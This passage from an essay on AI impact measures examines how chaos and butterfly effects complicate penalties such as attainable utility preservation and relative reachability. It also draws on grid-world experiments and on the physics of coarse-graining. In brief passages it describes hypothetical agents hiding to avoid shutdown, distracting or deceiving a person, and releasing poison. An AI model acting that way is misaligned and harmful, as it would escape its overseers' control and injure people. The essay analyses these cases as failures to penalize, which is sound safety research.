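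Mixing describes the long run. Before the filaments have spread, an action can still shift the probabilities, and a predictive measure should count that shift. It also matters which variables the observer is uncertain about. Park's example is the baker's map, which moves points around a square. The horizontal coordinate follows the doubling map, while vertical distances halve at each step. An observer who is unsure only of the vertical coordinate therefore becomes more certain over time. Park expects this not to be a problem for weather, where the equations link the variables so tightly that uncertainty about one soon spreads to all of them. In a simulation of Lorenz's three-equation model, a short line of starting points spread over the entire region that the system visits.

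Theories that define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect imply that the flap does not cause the tornado, but theories based on counterfactual dependence imply, with some adjustments, that it does. Park concludes that there is no correct answer, because the ordinary word "cause" covers two ideas that nearly always go together but do not here. The concept of a cause is useful mainly for getting things done, and nobody can prevent tornadoes by controlling butterflies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes one family of theories as based on the idea that if C really causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E.

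Designers of an impact measure need to choose whether to penalize interventional or counterfactual dependence, but they do not need to settle what "cause" means. Informal discussions often confuse the two kinds of dependence. The blog post *against butterfly effect* criticizes people for inferring, from two diverging simulations, a correlation between flaps and tornadoes that almost surely does not exist. Another post, *Does butterfly affect?*, proposes adding a little random noise at every moment, generating the whole range of possible futures, and asking how far one flap shifts that range. It credits the method to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. A reader objected that Pearl's counterfactuals hold everything else fixed, and that by this standard the flap can cause a hurricane to change course. The reader added that the post describes what Pearl calls an interventional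 analysis. In these terms, the proposal for impact measures is to penalize interventional effects and ignore counterfactual ones.

### Noise in the world and limits in the observer

The filter works only if something makes the future uncertain, and Armstrong's early discussion relied on the AI's own limits for this. He compared the name of the next US president with the name of a plant in his back garden. An AI that tracked every particle would have to rate the two facts as equally important, although the president seems to matter far more. The plant disturbs the particles around it, and the disturbance soon spreads over the planet. He wrote that if the plant had been another species, even the atoms in the sun would be in different places within eight minutes.

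An AI can judge the president to be more important only if it discards information. If two containers of gas are about to mix, for instance, it is worth remembering their average pressure but not the pressure in each. Any AI that cannot trace chaotic effects has to simplify in this way, and Armstrong suggested that these simplifications would amount to a coarse-graining. The predictor's limits would then determine how outcomes are grouped, whereas in the twenty-billion-questions method the designers' list determines this.

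In the discussion that followed, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that noise in the world would do much of the filtering. If a hurricane happens when an odd number of a million small events happen, changing any one event switches the outcome, so each event counterfactually determines whether there is a hurricane. If an observer has an independent chance pᵢ of being wrong about each of the other events, changing one event shifts the observer's probability of a hurricane by the product of the factors (1 − 2pᵢ). With a 1% chance of error about each of 100 other events, the shift is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With 1,000 other events, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than two in a billion, so even an observer who is 99% sure about each event cannot predict the effect of changing one.

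The commenter Wedrifid replied that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in the mind of someone who does not know what will happen. In the actual world, the laws of physics lead from the sneeze to the hurricane. A reader of *Does butterfly affect?* later raised the same objection to its noise, but conceded that to use one wing flap, a forecaster would have to track every other flap on the planet. Christiano answered that the AI's ignorance is enough, since the penalty refers to the AI's beliefs. Even if nothing is truly random, the small events may be hard to compute. Yao's XOR lemma shows that if many independent bits are each slightly hard for a limited computer to predict, it is almost impossible for that computer to predict whether their sum is odd. Christiano granted that defining the penalty by the AI's beliefs restricts where it can apply, perhaps severely.

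In wedrifid's better example, which does not involve chaos, someone asks an AI whether a certain program ever halts, and the AI answers yes. Because of how the program was designed, this answer proves a theorem, which opens up a new piece of applied physics and leads to a new way of producing energy. The one-word answer has a huge effect on the world, and a capable AI could predict most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a single predictable effect like this was enough to show that large unintended effects would not always cancel out in the probabilities. He was right, because averaging removes only those large effects whose direction nobody can predict. But a measure that left out a foreseeable revolution in energy would not be very useful.

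### How much of the future gives the agent away

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. Suppose someone lived in London in the 19th century, and we could not tell whether they had existed even with a partial description of them and all the evidence available today. Their predictive impact would be low, even though many people alive today may owe their existence to this person's effects on the weather and the timing of conceptions.

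The formal version uses two predictors. P is an ideal reasoner without limits on its computation, and E′ is the AI's own limited estimate of what P would conclude. Let b be the background information from before the AI starts, and g what happens in one slice of the future, perhaps the state of things in 50 years. The penalty is

R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|)

which is zero if even the ideal reasoner, reading the whole slice, would find it equally likely with and without the AI. This works if the AI's effects really are lost in the noise. But an ideal reasoner with that much data might always be able to detect the AI, however little it did.

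So Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting P read only a random sample containing a fraction ρ of the slice. R is now the smallest ρ at which the sample is, on average, more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. An AI that has reorganized the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to tell the hypotheses apart. This makes R larger when the impact is lower, so subtracting μR, as their formula does, would reward higher impact. A penalty would have to use something like 1/R.

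Suppose the slice consists of a billion independent facts, each of which is a coin toss without the AI. If the AI raises the probability of heads to 0.5 + ε for all of them, each fact in the sample multiplies the expected ratio by 1 + 4ε².

| What the AI does | Facts needed | Share of the slice (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts every fact from 50% to 60% | 59 | 0.00000006 |
| Shifts every fact from 50% to 51% | about 5,800 | 0.000006 |
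| Shifts every fact from 50% to 50.01% | about 58 million | 0.06 |
| Leaves one mark that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing anyway | about 9 | 0.000000009 |

The first three rows are in a sensible order. Their values are far apart, even though their summed differences are close, because sampling measures how quickly the evidence accumulates rather than whether it ever does.

The last row shows a fault in the formula: one harmless scratch on a stone is scored as easier to detect than a change to everything in the world. A sample of nine facts has only a nine in a billion chance of containing the scratch, but when it does, the ratio is a billion to one, and that rare case dominates the average. Using the median ratio instead would mostly fix this. The reasoner would then need half the slice to find the scratch, but only a little over a hundred facts to notice the shift to 60%.

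What can be detected also depends on the question asked. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that nobody today can tell whether Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, though the murders left plenty of evidence. Their formula avoids this problem because it concerns only whether X happened. But a limited AI still has to guess what an unlimited reasoner would notice, and someone has to have chosen the observer whose predictions count.

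### Poison with unknown victims

Arbital considers a rule that counts only foreseeable impacts. Under this rule, a lightning strike the AI aimed would count, but the strike's unintended effect on later hurricanes would not. The entry calls this a worrying confusion of the map with the territory, and asks whether the rule would let the AI release poison into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

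A measure that counts only predictable effects can still detect a harm whose individual victims are unpredictable, if it includes the right variable. Suppose that in a city of a million people, about 8,000 die in a normal year, each independently of the others, so that the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 89. An AI then releases a poison that kills another 1,000 people at random. Each resident's probability of dying that year rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, and nobody can predict whom the poison will kill. But the total number of deaths predictably rises from about 8,000 to about 9,000, or by about eleven standard deviations.

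| What the AI does | Largest change in any resident's probability of dying | Total variation distance for the number of deaths | Change in the expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the weather, changing who dies in storms but not how many are likely to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisons 1,000 residents at random | 0.001 | almost 1 | 1,000 |
| Poisons one resident at random | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 1 |
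| Kills one particular resident | almost 1 | 0.004 | about 1 |

Climate scientists depend on the same distinction between details and totals. Annan and Connolley (2005) explain in *Chaos and Climate* that chaos severely limits weather forecasts but appears to matter much less for the climate, which consists of averages. An agent changes which days will be stormy next year just by walking across a room. If it released enough greenhouse gas, it would also change how many stormy days to expect, and a predictive measure would count that change.

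Outcomes therefore still need to be grouped, even when only predictable effects are counted. Comparing the probability of each named resident's survival separately misses the poisoning. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over cells also misses it if each cell is an exact list of who lives and who dies, because no such list was ever likely. Summing the differences over these lists detects the poisoning, but the sum saturates when an action has minute effects on very many variables.

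Poisoning one person at random is harder to detect. It changes the probability of any particular number of deaths by a tiny amount compared with the normal variation from year to year, so a measure based on detection would treat the murder as noise. But the expected number of deaths still rises by one. The earth mover's distance captures this increase in full, because shifting the whole distribution up by one death adds the same distance however spread out the distribution is. To use it, though, the designers have to decide beforehand to count deaths.

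## Grouping outcomes by what agents can still achieve

The twenty billion questions approach and the predictive filter both require someone to choose macro-variables, such as the number of deaths in a city. A third approach groups states of the world by what an agent could still achieve from them. Two states count as the same outcome if the agent can pursue its goals equally well from both, however much they differ in detail.

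### Impact as something that happens to agents

The AI researcher Alexander Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that impact is not mainly a change in the state of the world. He had once tied it to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase turns into a red vase, but he then listed cases where this rule fails. They included going blind, getting locked in a room, and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. Each of these matters a great deal to the person but barely changes the objects around them.

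Conversely, jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would be a vast physical change, but it wouldn't make anyone less able to get what they want.

Turner's other argument is that how big a deal something feels does not depend on a person's ontology, meaning what they take the world to be made of. A $20,000 bonus would feel like just as big a deal to someone who had no idea what anything is made of, and learning that steam consists of water molecules doesn't change that. An apparent exception is people who learn that everything consists of particles, conclude that love cannot exist, and for a while cannot tell what is a big deal. Turner, who went through such a crisis himself, explains it as doubt about whether anything is worth attaining, since a new description of the world does not usually have this effect. He concludes that an event has an impact on someone when it changes their attainable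 utility, which is how well they can still get what they want.

Kaj Sotala, commenting on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gave an example of grouping states by what you can still achieve. A pile of money could be fifty steps in front of you, behind you, to your left, or to your right, and you can treat all four states as "money within reach". If the pile is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri changes nothing for you, because both states count as "money out of reach".

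Another commenter replied that a measure based on states would do just as well, because any useful agent already has a model of the world that ignores the air it displaces and gives weight to the humans who might get in its way. But an agent's model keeps what the agent needs for its own goals, so goals still determine which differences count. A harder problem, which Turner acknowledged in the comments, is that his argument explains why events strike people as important but doesn't specify what a machine should compute.

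### From reachable states to attainable goals

Two formulas try to turn the idea into a penalty. The older one, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna and colleagues, and it repairs the penalty that gave every irreversible action the maximum score of 1. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with the baseline state b by averaging the loss over all possible target states y:

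d(s; b) = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four states. Breaking one vase puts the two states in which it is intact out of reach, which gives a score of 1/2. Breaking both gives 3/4. The score therefore rises with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with 100 vases, each further breakage halves the number of states that remain reachable:

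| Vases broken out of 100 | Unreachability of the baseline | Relative reachability | Average loss with one goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 1 |

An agent that has broken ten vases loses almost nothing more by breaking the other ninety, because the formula treats every combination of broken and unbroken vases as a separate target with equal weight. The last column avoids this problem by recording, for each vase, whether the agent can still have it intact.

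The second formula, attainable utility preservation (AUP), allows goals of this kind. Turner proposed it in a blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, hoping that it would also weaken an agent's drives to protect itself and acquire resources. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and its value V_r(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent could collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted. Before each action, the agent compares the auxiliary values after acting with those after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling term.

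Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures have the form

d = Σ w_r f(V_r(b) − V_r(s))

where w_r is the weight on reward function r. In relative reachability there is one reward function for each state, paying 1 for getting there, and f counts only losses. In AUP the designers can choose any reward functions, and f is the absolute value, so gains count as well.

Penalizing gains can discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be shut down would lose nearly all its attainable rewards by doing nothing. If it hides in the factory, its attainable rewards rise above that baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on gains can also interfere with changes that people want.

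These are all values for the agent, whereas Turner's argument was about people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. An agent that changes the locks on someone's house and keeps the key can do everything it could do before, but the owner can't. Turner said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had wanted an agent that would do well by preserving its ability to do many different things, even if it knew nothing about the goal people really had in mind. This works best when people will later ask the same agent to pursue that goal.

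### The cells that a set of rewards creates

Any set of reward functions induces a coarse-graining. Two states s and t belong to the same cell when all their values agree:

s ≅ t if and only if V_r(s) = V_r(t) for every r in the set

Turner and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance in a space with one dimension for each reward function. All the states in a cell sit at the same point in that space, so moving between them adds no penalty. Some cells are further apart than others, unlike in Armstrong and Levinstein's grouping, which only records whether two states are in the same cell.

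Suppose an agent has to cross a room that contains a vase. It can stand still, walk around the vase, or walk through it. Walking stirs the air, so at noon the molecules will be in arrangement 2 instead of arrangement 1. For simplicity, each reward function gives a one-time reward of 1 if its condition is met, there is no discounting, and the penalty is the average absolute difference from standing still.

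| Reward functions in the set | Values if the agent stands still | Values if it walks around | Values if it walks through | Penalty for walking around | Penalty for walking through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the door; turn on the lamp | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be at the door; turn on the lamp; have an intact vase | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Arrangement 1 at noon; arrangement 2 at noon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

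The first set puts all three outcomes, including the broken vase, in one cell. The second separates the broken vase from the rest. The third separates standing still from walking around, a difference no person would care about, but groups the intact vase with the broken one.

Adding a vase reward to a large set of air rewards is not enough. With 999 reward functions for arrangements of air and one for the vase, walking either way changes the air values by 0.1 on average, and breaking the vase adds 1/1,000 to the penalty. If the careful route is worth 0.90 to the agent and the route through the vase is worth 0.95, μ has to exceed 50 before the agent prefers the careful route. But when μ is 50, the scaled penalty for disturbing the air is about 5, which is more than either route is worth, so the agent stands still.

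Krakovna ranked this as her main worry in an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. She expected randomly chosen utility functions to mostly reward specific configurations of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive the molecules would avoid this problem, but it might fail to notice poisonous gas in the room.

### When no exact state comes back

Chaos is a particular problem for relative reachability because the measure's targets are exact states. An agent in a small grid world can put everything back where it was, but in a chaotic world, the microstates it could reach after acting are practically never among those it could have reached after doing nothing.

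Suppose a world has a million microstates, and the agent could still reach 1,000 of them from the baseline. If it makes a cup of tea, it can reach a different 1,000. If it burns the house down, it can reach only 10, none of them among the original 1,000.

| What the agent does | Microstates it can still reach | Relative reachability | Same formula with absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
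| Makes tea | 1,000 others | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Burns the house down | 10 others | 0.001 | 0.00101 |

Tea and arson get the same score because the agent loses access to all 1,000 original states in either case. Counting gains as well makes the problem worse, since the tea drinker's robot gains access to more new microstates than the arsonist does.

Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large state spaces in which the agent gets partial credit for coming close to a target. They replace the reward of 1 for reaching y exactly with e^(−δ), where δ is a chosen distance between the agent's state and y. This reward is 1 at the target and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. If δ is zero for identical states and infinite for all others, the variant reduces to the original formula. In this variant, δ replaces the cells in determining which outcomes count as similar. The formula does not specify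 δ, but a useful one would have to be small between two rooms that differ only in their air and large between either of them and a room with a broken vase.

In the online discussion, Krakovna argued that preserving options is still possible in a world where every action, including inaction, is irreversible. If the set of utility functions includes a reward for having vases, breaking a vase makes that reward harder to get, even though every branch of the future contains different exact states. She expected chaos to cause no further problems once somebody found a set that irrelevant details did not dominate.

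The doubling map shows when she is right. The two starting points are again 0.2 and 0.2 + 2⁻²⁰, and the only reward is 1, given if the point is in the upper half at step 19.

| Agent | Value from the first start | Value from the second start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the start exactly but cannot move the point | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the start only to within 2⁻¹⁰ and cannot move the point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
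| Knows the start exactly and can first shift the point by up to 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent's ignorance removes the difference, as in the predictive measures. In the third, the agent can correct for the difference, because a small shift at the start is enough to put the point in the upper half from anywhere. Rewards for vases are mostly like this, since a capable agent can keep a vase safe in any weather. The first row remains a problem. If the set rewards sunshine in Texas on a given date, and the agent can forecast the weather but not control it, the penalty includes the butterfly effect.

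### Tests in small worlds

The 2019 experiments with AUP used five grid worlds, including the one where the box can get stuck in a corner and one where the agent can disable its own off-switch. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward functions by assigning each state a random number between 0 and 1, and did not tell the agent what counted as a side effect. The full version of AUP, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the world, behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability failed in two, including the off-switch world, although the researchers thought it would pass with AUP's baseline and absolute differences.

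In the box world, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from getting the box stuck. If the values of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number to find one that protected the box. The result suggests that the values of many goals rise and fall together, because a stuck box makes most of them harder to achieve. But these worlds have only dozens of states and leave out details such as the movement of air. The designers had already done the coarse-graining when they drew the grid, so a random reward function could hardly reward anything irrelevant.

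SafeLife offered a harder test. It turns Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, into a game with an agent that moves around the grid. Simple starting patterns can develop chaotically, and the agent can disturb them just by coming near. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) says that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

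*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects as the earth mover's distance between where the green cells ended up and where they would have been without the agent.

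Assigning a random number to every state was impractical with billions of states, so the researchers had the system learn a simpler description:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learned to squeeze each view into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
3. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
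4. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, while the weight on the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Two states were therefore in the same group if the agent could get the same total of this one number from both, and nobody had chosen what the number stood for. The researchers compared AUP with two other versions of the same learning algorithm (PPO), one with no penalty and one with a simple penalty for every grid cell that differed from the start of the game.

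| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty | Simple penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |
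| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

The last task matters most here because it is the only one of the four in which the world keeps changing unpredictably. The simple penalty fails there and AUP does well. However, the simple penalty also used the starting state as its baseline, so it penalized the agent for cells that would have changed anyway. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of AUP's advantage came from grouping states by attainable reward and how much came from its better baseline.

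It is also unclear why the learned number worked. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns lowers the value of most goals, so almost any one goal can be used to detect it. A random projection of the screen, used instead of the autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% in the last task but did little in the others. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the reverse of the earlier finding, and longer encodings usually increased side effects. The longer encodings were also harder to learn, so finer cells are not necessarily worse. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and results varied with the set of levels.

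*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, says that it remains hard to define a side-effect measure general enough for many settings. Few tests of AUP seem to have been done since. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies AUP's penalty to language-model agents, but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers. This provides little evidence about whether attainable goals give good cells, because the penalty counts only the differences that the overseers notice.

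### Rewards as a description of the world

Turner and Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, disagreed about whether AUP avoids the problem of choosing a representation, meaning the set of variables an agent uses to describe the world. In the discussion on pessimism, Filan argued that turning on any computer that does important work has large butterfly effects. He found it hard to see how an impact measure could handle these effects without a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is, though he called this more an impression than a belief.

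Turner thought that representation looks like a problem only because people are confused about what kind of thing impact is. He considered discrete "effects" fuzzy mental constructs and thought designers of an impact measure should instead ask a question that does not mention butterfly effects. As a test, he asked what AUP would do in a chaotic world if its only auxiliary reward was 1 while the agent was switched on and 0 otherwise. Scrambled weather would hardly change the agent's ability to earn that reward, so the penalty would not saturate.

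Filan argued that the distribution of reward functions effectively defines a representation, and that if it differs too much from what people care about, either the agent will be unable to do anything realistic or the penalty will miss harmful effects. The vase example supports him, since the air rewards produce the first failure and the rewards for the door and the lamp produce the second. Turner's survival reward lets the agent act but can miss harmful effects, because a hurricane that kills thousands of people need not affect whether the agent stays on. Turner is right that designers using AUP don't have to list effects, but they still have to choose rewards, and those rewards determine which effects count.

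John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty in a comment on Turner's post. An agent that maximizes expected utility maximizes E[u(X)], where X stands for variables in its model of the world. Its utility is therefore a function of those variables rather than of states of the world, and the variables need not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy.

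An AI trying to preserve such a person's attainable utility could preserve E[u(X)], the happiness the person can come to expect for the ghosts, but then deceiving the person would work as well as anything else. It could instead preserve u(X) itself, but no action in the real world makes a ghost more or less happy. Turner agreed and added a case in which a person is about to drive off a cliff. Another moment's thought would make them realize this and lower their estimate of what they can attain, so the AI distracts them. He conceded that the definitions were not precise enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid this problem by penalizing actions that leave people catastrophically less able to achieve their goals, without requiring the AI to work out what those goals are.

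## Letting the structure of the world choose the groups

Every approach so far requires somebody to decide which differences count, by listing variables, specifying an observer or choosing rewards. Designers could avoid this if the world's states already fell into groups and they only had to find them. Gases are the best evidence that this sometimes happens. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet its pressure, volume and temperature obey a law with no terms for individual molecules. If someone heats a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by ten percent for practically every microstate the air could have been in. Most ways of sorting the same microstates give no such law. For example, if we sort them by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the container is odd or even, knowing that the number is odd now does not help us predict whether it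 will be odd a second later.

### Entropy and the experimenter

Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether such groupings belong to the gas or to the people who measure it. Much of the argument concerns entropy, which measures the size of a cell:

S = k log W

Here W is the volume of all the microstates in the cell and k is a constant. Redrawing the cells changes W, and therefore the entropy, even though nothing has happened to the molecules.

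In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded that entropy is "anthropomorphic". He gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, which physicists describe by its temperature, pressure and volume in some experiments and by its temperature, strain and electric polarization in others. Each set of variables has its own entropy function, so it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the variables.

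*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) presents a thought experiment in which argon comes in two kinds that differ only in whether they dissolve in whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Half a mole of each kind mixes. A physicist who has never heard of whifnium treats both samples as the same gas and records no change in entropy. A later physicist, who can use whifnium to separate the two kinds again, records an increase of nR ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. The atoms follow the same paths in both accounts, and Jaynes considers both physicists correct.

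Jaynes adds, however, that the variables experimenters choose must have reproducible connections, such as an equation of state, before the entropy of the chosen set will obey a second law. In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2018), the philosopher Katie Robertson builds the opposing view on a similar requirement. She rejects the usual defense of coarse-graining, which is that our instruments are too imprecise to tell the members of a cell apart, for two reasons. First, a grouping can match the precision of our instruments and still have no laws of its own. Second, physicists don't use the resolution of a microscope to derive large-scale equations, and a better microscope would not lead them to choose different groupings.

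In her view, a grouping is justified if it is autonomous, meaning that the future of the variables it keeps depends on their present values and not on the details it discards. She gives the center of mass of Cambridge's population as an example of a grouping that probably lacks autonomy. Anyone can calculate it, but it is useless as a higher-level description if the only way to predict its movement is to follow every resident and average again. By contrast, a shape called a glider in the Game of Life crosses the grid at a quarter of the maximum possible speed, so a player can often predict where it will be without working out which squares switch on and off.

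Autonomy also gives Robertson an answer to a complaint that Jaynes made in 1965. The entropy of an exact probability distribution never changes, because the laws of mechanics preserve volume, just as a drop of ink keeps its volume as it spreads through water. Some physicists obtained an increase by coarse-graining the distribution again after every small step. Jaynes objected that the increase then comes only from the coarse-graining and has no physical significance. Robertson replies that there are two routes to a later time:

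- Coarse-grain after every small step.
- Follow the exact distribution all the way and coarse-grain only once, at the end.

If the grouping is autonomous, both routes give the same answer, so repeated coarse-graining cannot be what produces the increase.

The routes do not always agree. In the spin-echo experiment, atomic spins in a magnetic field drift out of step until they appear disordered, and then a radio pulse makes them realign and emit a signal. Someone who had discarded the correlations between the spins would not have predicted the realignment. Robertson responds that coarse-graining should work only where the discarded details do not matter, and that they usually don't.

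The success of statistical mechanics counts in Robertson's favor, as te Vrugt (2021) also suggests. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, add that if entropy were only a lack of knowledge, an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it. But Robertson concedes that which description is useful may depend on who is using it. A being small enough to push individual molecules around might not find the second law an obvious regularity. The two positions are therefore largely compatible, since people do choose the variables, as Jaynes says, but few of the possible choices yield laws, as Robertson says.

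### A test for autonomy

Autonomy has an exact form for a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. A grouping is lumpable if every member of a cell has the same probability of moving to each other cell. In symbols, for any two states i and i′ in one cell, and for every cell B,

Σ P(i → j) = Σ P(i′ → j), summing over all states j in B

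The table gives the probability of moving from each state of a four-state chain to each of the others, followed by the totals for two ways of grouping the states.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To {1,2} | To {3,4} | To {1,3} | To {2,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
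| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The grouping {1,2}, {3,4} passes. Only state 1 leads directly to 3 and only state 2 leads directly to 4, but the system leaves the pair with probability 0.1 from either state. Someone who knows only the current pair can therefore forecast future pairs as well as someone who knows the exact state. The chance of being in the starting pair is 0.9 after one step and 0.82 after two.

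The grouping {1,3}, {2,4} fails because the system moves to {2,4} with probability 0.4 from state 1 but 0.15 from state 3. Forecasting the next cell from {1,3} therefore requires knowing how likely each of the two states is, which depends on the system's history.

Of the fifteen ways to group four states, only three pass: {1,2}, {3,4}; each state by itself; and all four together. The last two would pass in any chain, so the transition probabilities determine a single nontrivial grouping, without reference to anyone's preferences.

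Lumpability is also the property an impact measure needs in order to ignore small disturbances. Suppose an agent's action moves the system from state 1 to state 2. If the states are grouped into the cells {1,2} and {3,4}, this never changes the probability of either cell. If the agent instead moves the system from state 1 to state 3, the probability of {1,2} is lower by 1 immediately, by 0.8 one step later, and by 0.11 after ten steps. Under the grouping {1,3} and {2,4}, that same move stays inside a cell and so appears harmless, but one step later it has changed the cells' probabilities by 0.25, because they depend on a detail the grouping discarded.

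In a deterministic chaotic system, the leak is hard to avoid. All the transition probabilities are 0 or 1, so a grouping is lumpable only if all the members of a cell move to the same cell. In the doubling map, 0.2 and 0.3 both start in the lower half, but 0.2 moves to 0.4, still in the lower half, and 0.3 moves to 0.6, in the upper half. No other division of the circle into a finite number of intervals works either, because every interval doubles in length at each step until it covers the whole circle and has points in every cell.

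The halves do have a law of their own if we assume that the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in its half. Which half the point is in at each later step is then like the toss of a fair coin. When physicists derive the laws of gases, they similarly assume that the discarded details carry no extra information at the start. Shalizi and Moore say that their approach does not explain why it is legitimate to treat an unstable mechanical system as if it were random. So in a deterministic chaotic world, most of the filtering comes from the assumption about probabilities, as it does in measures that count only predictable effects.

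### Too many groupings pass

Only two groupings are lumpable in every chain, and neither is useful in an impact measure. One gives each state its own cell, so no cell contains two states whose transition probabilities could differ. The other puts all the states in one cell, so every state is certain to stay in it. Shalizi and Moore mention the single cell as a scheme that makes perfect predictions but captures nothing important. Lumpability therefore cannot be the only requirement.

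There may also be many lumpable groupings between these extremes. Suppose a vase breaks with probability 0.01 each day and then stays broken, while the air in the room is in arrangement 1 or 2 and switches with probability 0.1 each day, whatever happens to the vase. Grouping the four possible states by the condition of the vase is lumpable, because every state with an intact vase has the same chance of leading to a broken one. Grouping them by the arrangement of the air is lumpable for the same reason, so lumpability gives no reason to prefer the first grouping, even though the second puts intact and broken vases in the same cell.

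Physics has the same surplus. One can describe a fluid by its overall temperature and pressure or by the density at every point, and both descriptions have well-tested laws. Shalizi and Moore argue that the two coexist because they answer different questions, not because one is more objective. In their method, the choice of a question comes first:

1. Choose the variables to observe and predict.
2. Check whether their present values predict their future as well as their whole history does.
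3. If not, add variables until they do, and drop distinctions that make no difference to the predictions.

The position of a particle moving at a constant speed is not enough to predict where it will be next, but its position and velocity are. Once someone has chosen the initial variables, the physical laws determine a unique coarsest grouping that predicts them as well as possible, but the laws do not determine which variables to choose.

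This method could help the designers of an impact measure complete a list of variables. If they started with the number of deaths per year, this year's number would not be enough to predict next year's. They would then have to add the ages of the population, the spread of diseases and whatever else turned out to matter. But the method would not give them a reason to start with deaths.

An impact measure has to keep some variables that nobody can normally predict, because an agent might start to control them. Shalizi and Moore point out that if we measure the pressure and energy of a liter of gas once a year, each measurement is useless for predicting the next, so the best grouping for prediction puts everything in one cell. The same happens with the doubling map if we record only which half the state is in at each step, because the records behave like coin tosses. Suppose the upper half means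 that a hurricane strikes. A grouping chosen only for prediction would merge the halves, and an impact measure based on it would miss hurricanes, including one that an agent had caused on purpose.

Real groupings are also rarely perfectly autonomous. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, argues that autonomy comes in degrees. If the system left the pair {1,2} with probability 0.10 from state 1 and 0.11 from state 2, the pair would strictly fail the test but still be a good summary for most purposes. Someone would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

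### Scoring the levels

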